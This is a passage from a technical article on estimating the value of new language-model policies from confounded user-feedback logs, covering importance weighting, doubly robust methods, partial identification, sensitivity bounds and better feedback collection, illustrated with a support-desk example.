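where π_b is the behaviour policy and ρ_t is the new policy's probability of token t, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, divided by the old policy's. The average of wR over the log then has the new policy's value as its expected value. The company must have stored the probabilities actually used in sampling, including the effect of any setting that stops the model from choosing unlikely words.

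Each ratio ρ_t averages 1 under the old policy, but its square averages more than 1. Suppose the average square is 1.05 whatever the preceding tokens were. This is a small difference between policies, equivalent to choosing between two words 61% to 39% instead of 50% to 50%. Over 100 tokens, however, the average square of the weight is

E[w²] = 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.

An estimate from 10,000 logged responses is then about as precise as one from 76 responses written by the new policy. At 500 tokens, the average squared weight for a whole response is about 39 billion, and the log is useless for this purpose. *VESPO* (2026) calls plain importance weighting impractical for this reason, and *EPIC* (2026) makes the same point about long sequences of decisions. The method works when the policies hardly differ. If the average squared weight is 1.001 per token, it is only 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens.

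Developers usually accept some bias in exchange for less variance. PPO, a standard training algorithm, uses only the current token's ratio, without correcting for how likely the preceding text is under the new policy. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token is 2% more likely under the new policy, the correct weight is about 7 for a 100-token response and about 52 for a 200-token one, but GSPO assigns 1.02 to both.

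Zhang, Ye and Jin (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, multiply the importance ratios only up to the current token. They prove that this corrects each token's term in the gradient without bias and with less variance than the full product. The proof concerns each token's value when the new policy writes the rest of the response. But a user's rating of a logged response also reflects the later tokens, which the old policy wrote.

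### Adding a model of the ratings

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a rating model r̂:

E[Σ_a π_θ(a | X) r̂(X, a)] + E[w(X, A)(R − r̂(X, A))].

The estimate is correct if either the weights or the rating model is correct, like the earlier estimate that combined two bridges. In the support desk example, a language model sent long answers to 20% of people with brief messages and 80% of people with long ones. A developer who wants the value of always sending long answers might wrongly set r̂ to 0.56, the average rating of long answers in the log. The correct weights are 5 for brief messages and 1.25 for long ones. With these weights, the second term adds 0.09, which gives the true value of 0.65.

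Lin and colleagues applied this approach to language models, as far as they know for the first time. Their method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), uses texts that researchers assigned to readers at random, and weights each reader's response by how likely the new model is to write that text. A doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a rating model, which can be trained on confounded data because the weights correct its errors.

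In one test, respondents read texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong, on a scale from 0 to 100. To imitate extreme confounding, Lin and colleagues trained the rating model on the same scores with their signs reversed. A language model that relied only on this rating model did significantly worse than one trained with the correct scores, while DR-CPO did no worse and even improved.

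The improvement is odd, since a rating model that is wrong about everything should only add noise. GPT-4 judged the 600 comparisons for each method, and it agreed only weakly with people, although people agreed with each other even less. The guarantee is also weaker in practice. A fixed list of texts gives any newly written text probability zero, so the list alone can't supply the weights for a model that writes freely. Lin and colleagues instead used probabilities estimated by a language model, and if those are wrong, a wrong rating model does cause bias.

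*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pairwise comparisons. Its method, DRPO, trains a policy to beat the reference policy, which generated the logged responses. DRPO needs a preference model and the reference policy's probabilities. The estimate's bias is at most proportional to the product of their errors, which is 1% if each error is 10%. In a test on film reviews with a known answer, the estimate stayed far from that answer only when both the preference model and the probabilities were wrong.

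GPT-4o preferred DRPO's summaries of Reddit posts to those of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. In dialogue, the version of DRPO that uses a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched DPO. These gains are useful, but they concern errors in the preference model. DRPO assumes that the reference policy drew both responses from the prompt alone, which excludes confounding by hidden intent.

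The same limit applies to Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, who drops the assumption that the sigmoid function correctly links rewards to preferences.

### What a confounded log can still rule out

If the log omits what determined the responses, the analyst can at least calculate which values are possible. At the original support desk, half the users received long answers, and half of those were satisfied. The log doesn't show how the other users would have rated long answers, but their satisfaction rate must lie between 0 and 1. The value of sending everyone long answers is therefore between

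0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

For short answers, which satisfied 70% of the users who got them, the range is 0.35 to 0.85. Both ranges contain the true values, 0.65 and 0.55. The effect of long answers could be anything from 0.25 − 0.85 = −0.60 to 0.75 − 0.35 = +0.40, so we can't tell from the log whether long answers help or harm.

This approach is called partial identification. With two possible answers and ratings between 0 and 1, the range for the effect always has a width of 1 and always contains zero. More records make the endpoints more precise but do not narrow the range. The result is worse for free text, because any exact response is so rare that the range for its average rating is almost 0 to 1.

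Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden intent could have influenced the choice of answer. In the marginal sensitivity model, the odds that a user with any given intent gets a long answer are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for users overall. A Γ of 1 means no confounding.

| Γ | Value of long answers | Value of short answers | Effect of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
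| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.63 to 0.75 | −0.33 to −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.78 | −0.40 to +0.08 |
| 4 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.81 | −0.50 to +0.25 |
| No limit | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 | −0.60 to +0.40 |

At the desk, the overall odds of a long answer are 1 to 1, and the odds for users who want depth are 4 to 1, so the correct Γ is 4. An analyst who assumed a Γ of 1.5 would confidently conclude that long answers do harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. That advice is sound only if Γ is large enough, which the analyst can't determine from the log. But the analyst can check how much recorded traits change the odds and judge whether intent could change them more.

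Long conversations make the problem harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such an analysis applied to sepsis treatment and to a trial for autistic children. The analysis could still compare policies at a Γ above 5 when only one decision was confounded, but the ranges became uninformative near 1.5 when every decision was. The weight on a sequence can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ at each step, and these errors multiply, so at Γ = 1.5 the weight can be wrong by a factor of about 7.6 after five steps.

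A developer can also use these ranges to choose a policy. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, propose maximising either the lowest possible value of a policy or its lowest possible improvement over a baseline. With Γ = 2, the first rule ranks always sending short answers (at least 0.55) above always sending long ones (at least 0.38). The second rule, with the current agent as the baseline, would keep that agent, because it satisfies 60% of users in the log and neither alternative is guaranteed to do as well. This avoids the worst mistake here but also forgoes the gain from long answers.

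Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data, but list both as open research.

### Bounds for robots and games

Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University has extended such bounds to sequences of decisions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, calculate an upper bound on the best achievable value from each state by working backwards:

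V̄_t(s) = max_a { P(a | s) (r̃(s, a) + E[V̄_{t+1}(S′) | s, a]) + (1 − P(a | s)) (b + max_{s′} V̄_{t+1}(s′)) }.

Here r̃ is the average logged reward and b is the largest possible reward. The formula uses the observed reward and next state when the logged action was a, and assumes the best possible reward and next state otherwise. For one step at the support desk, it reproduces the upper ends of the ranges, 0.75 and 0.85.

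Their example is a robot learning to walk, for which the true value of being stable is 5.5 and of being unstable is 5.0. From a competent demonstrator's log, standard methods estimate both values as 10. From an incompetent demonstrator's log, they estimate −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so stability looks harmful.

Li and colleagues use the upper bound to guide a robot as it learns by trial and error. They add V̄_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) − V̄_t(S_t) to the reward at each step. Over a whole attempt these additions sum to −V̄₁(S₁), which depends only on where the robot started, so they can't change which policy is best. A poor bound may slow learning, but a robot that keeps learning can still find the best policy.

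*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapted this to continuous movements. The adaptation required replacing both maximisations with approximations, which gives up the strict guarantee, but the method outperformed shaping methods that ignored confounding.

A learner that can't experiment needs a lower bound on each action's value instead. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim get one by assuming the worst possible reward and next state whenever the logged action differs from the one being evaluated. They tested this on twelve Atari games in which an expert player saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. After subtracting the score of random play, their method averaged 1.04 times the expert's score, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 times for the standard methods.

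The result is impressive, but the games suited the method. The researchers hid parts of the screen that the expert looked at but didn't need, such as the opponent's position in Pong, so a good policy was still possible without them. The logged player was also skilled. When the worst reward is zero, the one-step lower bound for an action is the share of all cases in which someone took that action and succeeded, which favours actions that a good player takes often. At the support desk, the shares are 25% for long answers and 35% for short ones, so following the same rule leads to the wrong choice, short answers.

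### The agent's choice as a clue

When an agent senses what users want, its choices are also a clue to the hidden state. In *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Shi and Qi (2026) propose a "super-policy" that takes the agent's recommendation as an input. Given context s and recommendation a′, it picks the action a with the highest E[R(a) | S = s, A = a′], where R(a) is the reward that a would bring. Because a super-policy can always follow or ignore the recommendation, the best one is at least as good as both the agent and the best policy that doesn't use the recommendation.

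In the version of the support desk where long answers help users who want depth and annoy the rest, the recommendation is informative.

| Agent recommends | Share of users | Satisfied if short | Satisfied if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Short answer | 50% | 70% | 56% |

Following the agent's recommendations satisfies 57% of users, and sending everyone short answers satisfies 55%. If the system also knows whether the user opened the detailed help page, it can satisfy 57.8% by sending a long answer only when the agent recommends one and the user opened the page.

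An agent's choices can help even when they are reliably wrong. In an example by Wang and colleagues, an agent who always does the opposite of what the hidden variable calls for earns −0.6, the best policy that doesn't use the agent's choice earns 0.4, and the super-policy earns 1.0. The super-policy gains nothing if the agent's choice is unrelated to the hidden variable. This is the case when the agent is a chat model that reads only the logged text, because its choice of reply adds nothing to what the text shows about the user.

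The approach therefore needs someone or something with extra information to recommend an action each time, even after deployment. It suits a support desk that keeps its agents, or a product where users choose a response style from a menu, but not a company that wants to replace its agents.

It also doesn't avoid the identification problem. Among users for whom the agent chose and sent a long answer, the log shows that 44% were satisfied, but not that 40% would have been satisfied with a short one. Wang and colleagues use proxies to recover the missing figure. The company could also measure it directly by recording the agent's recommendation and then tossing a coin to decide which answer to send. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) includes this kind of experiment, called counterfactual randomisation, in its discussion of policies that take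 the agent's intended action into account. But agents might recommend less carefully once they know that a coin toss can override their choice.

### Collecting better feedback

Several changes to how a company collects feedback would make its next log easier to learn from.

| Change | Main cost | What it makes possible | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise a small share of responses | Some users get worse answers | Estimating the effect of each response | Users choose whether to rate |
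| Ask users for their goal | An extra question before each answer | Comparing users with the same stated goal | Mistaken or vague replies |
| Assign prompts to raters at random | Raters' pay | Measuring what raters in general prefer | Raters don't know what the original user wanted |
| Choose at random whom to ask for a rating | Interruptions and reminders | Estimating average satisfaction | Hidden intent may still influence the response |

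Randomising responses gives the strongest guarantee about their effects, and it may need little data. To estimate the effect of long answers with a standard error of 0.05, the support desk needs about 400 randomised answers, compared with 10,000 records using the coin-toss flag or 1,400 using the better pair of proxies. If long answers help some users and annoy others, choosing the length at random would satisfy 52.5% of users, while the agent satisfies 57%, so the experiment would leave about 18 more people dissatisfied. That is a small harm at a support desk, but in medicine or crisis counselling a company should randomise only among responses that experts consider acceptable.

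Comparing many models takes more labels, but the models can share them. In the design by Jin and Syrgkanis, the company uses data from a small experiment to train a rating model to predict how people respond to texts, then runs each candidate model on stored prompts and scores the output. They prove that the experiment and these runs identify each model's value, so the confounded log is used only to reduce error. The proof covers single responses, not conversations, and the experiment must include texts like those the candidates write.

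They tested this by recommending one of 20 models to summarise each news article. The users were simulated, and an AI judge scored the summaries from 0 to 1. The table shows how far, on average, the recommended model fell short of the best one.

| Data used | 2,000 log records | 20,000 log records |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only, 20 labels | 0.0170 | 0.0140 |
| Experiment only, 200 labels | 0.0121 | 0.0118 |

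The confounded log gave better results than 20 randomised labels but not than 200, and making it ten times larger hardly helped. The differences are small, partly because the confounding did little harm in this test. The experiment-only rows also vary by up to 0.003 with the size of a log they don't use, which indicates the noise level. When Jin and Syrgkanis changed the reward so that only nearly perfect summaries scored well, the average shortfall was 0.038 for the experiment alone and 0.048 for the log alone.

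Asking users what they want still leaves a lot of confounding if even a few replies are wrong and an agent continues to act on the true intent. At the original desk, where the true effect is +0.10, comparing users who state the same goal gives an estimated effect of +0.08 if 99% of replies are right, +0.02 if 95% are right and −0.04 if 90% are right. The company could instead treat the replies as one of two proxies, or have a model choose the answer from the stated goal and the message alone.

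Assigning prompts to raters at random breaks the link between who writes a prompt and who judges the response. In the earlier example about drug interactions, the ratings would measure what users in general prefer rather than what the people who ask that question prefer. Random assignment would also supply the combinations of prompt and rater's objective that were missing from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's training data. But a hired rater can't know that the person who asked for a pasta recipe is vegan, so a company that wants to serve its current users would learn more from the users themselves.

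Choosing at random whom to ask for a rating reduces selection bias only if most of those people reply. If 80% reply and 60% of those who reply are satisfied, the satisfaction rate among everyone asked is between 48% and 68%. If only 10% reply and the same share of them are satisfied, it is between 6% and 96%. A company is therefore better off working to get replies from a small random sample than showing a rating button to everyone.

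An AI judge can make estimates from a small sample of user ratings more precise. Suppose a judge scores 100,000 conversations at 0.72 on average, and on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations the users' own ratings average 0.08 below the judge's scores, so the corrected estimate is 0.64. A biased judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the chosen users reply. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) develops this kind of correction for ranking models and shows which comparisons are most worth labelling. The company can ask for ratings more often where the judge is least reliable, as long as it records the probability of asking and weights each rating by the inverse of that probability.
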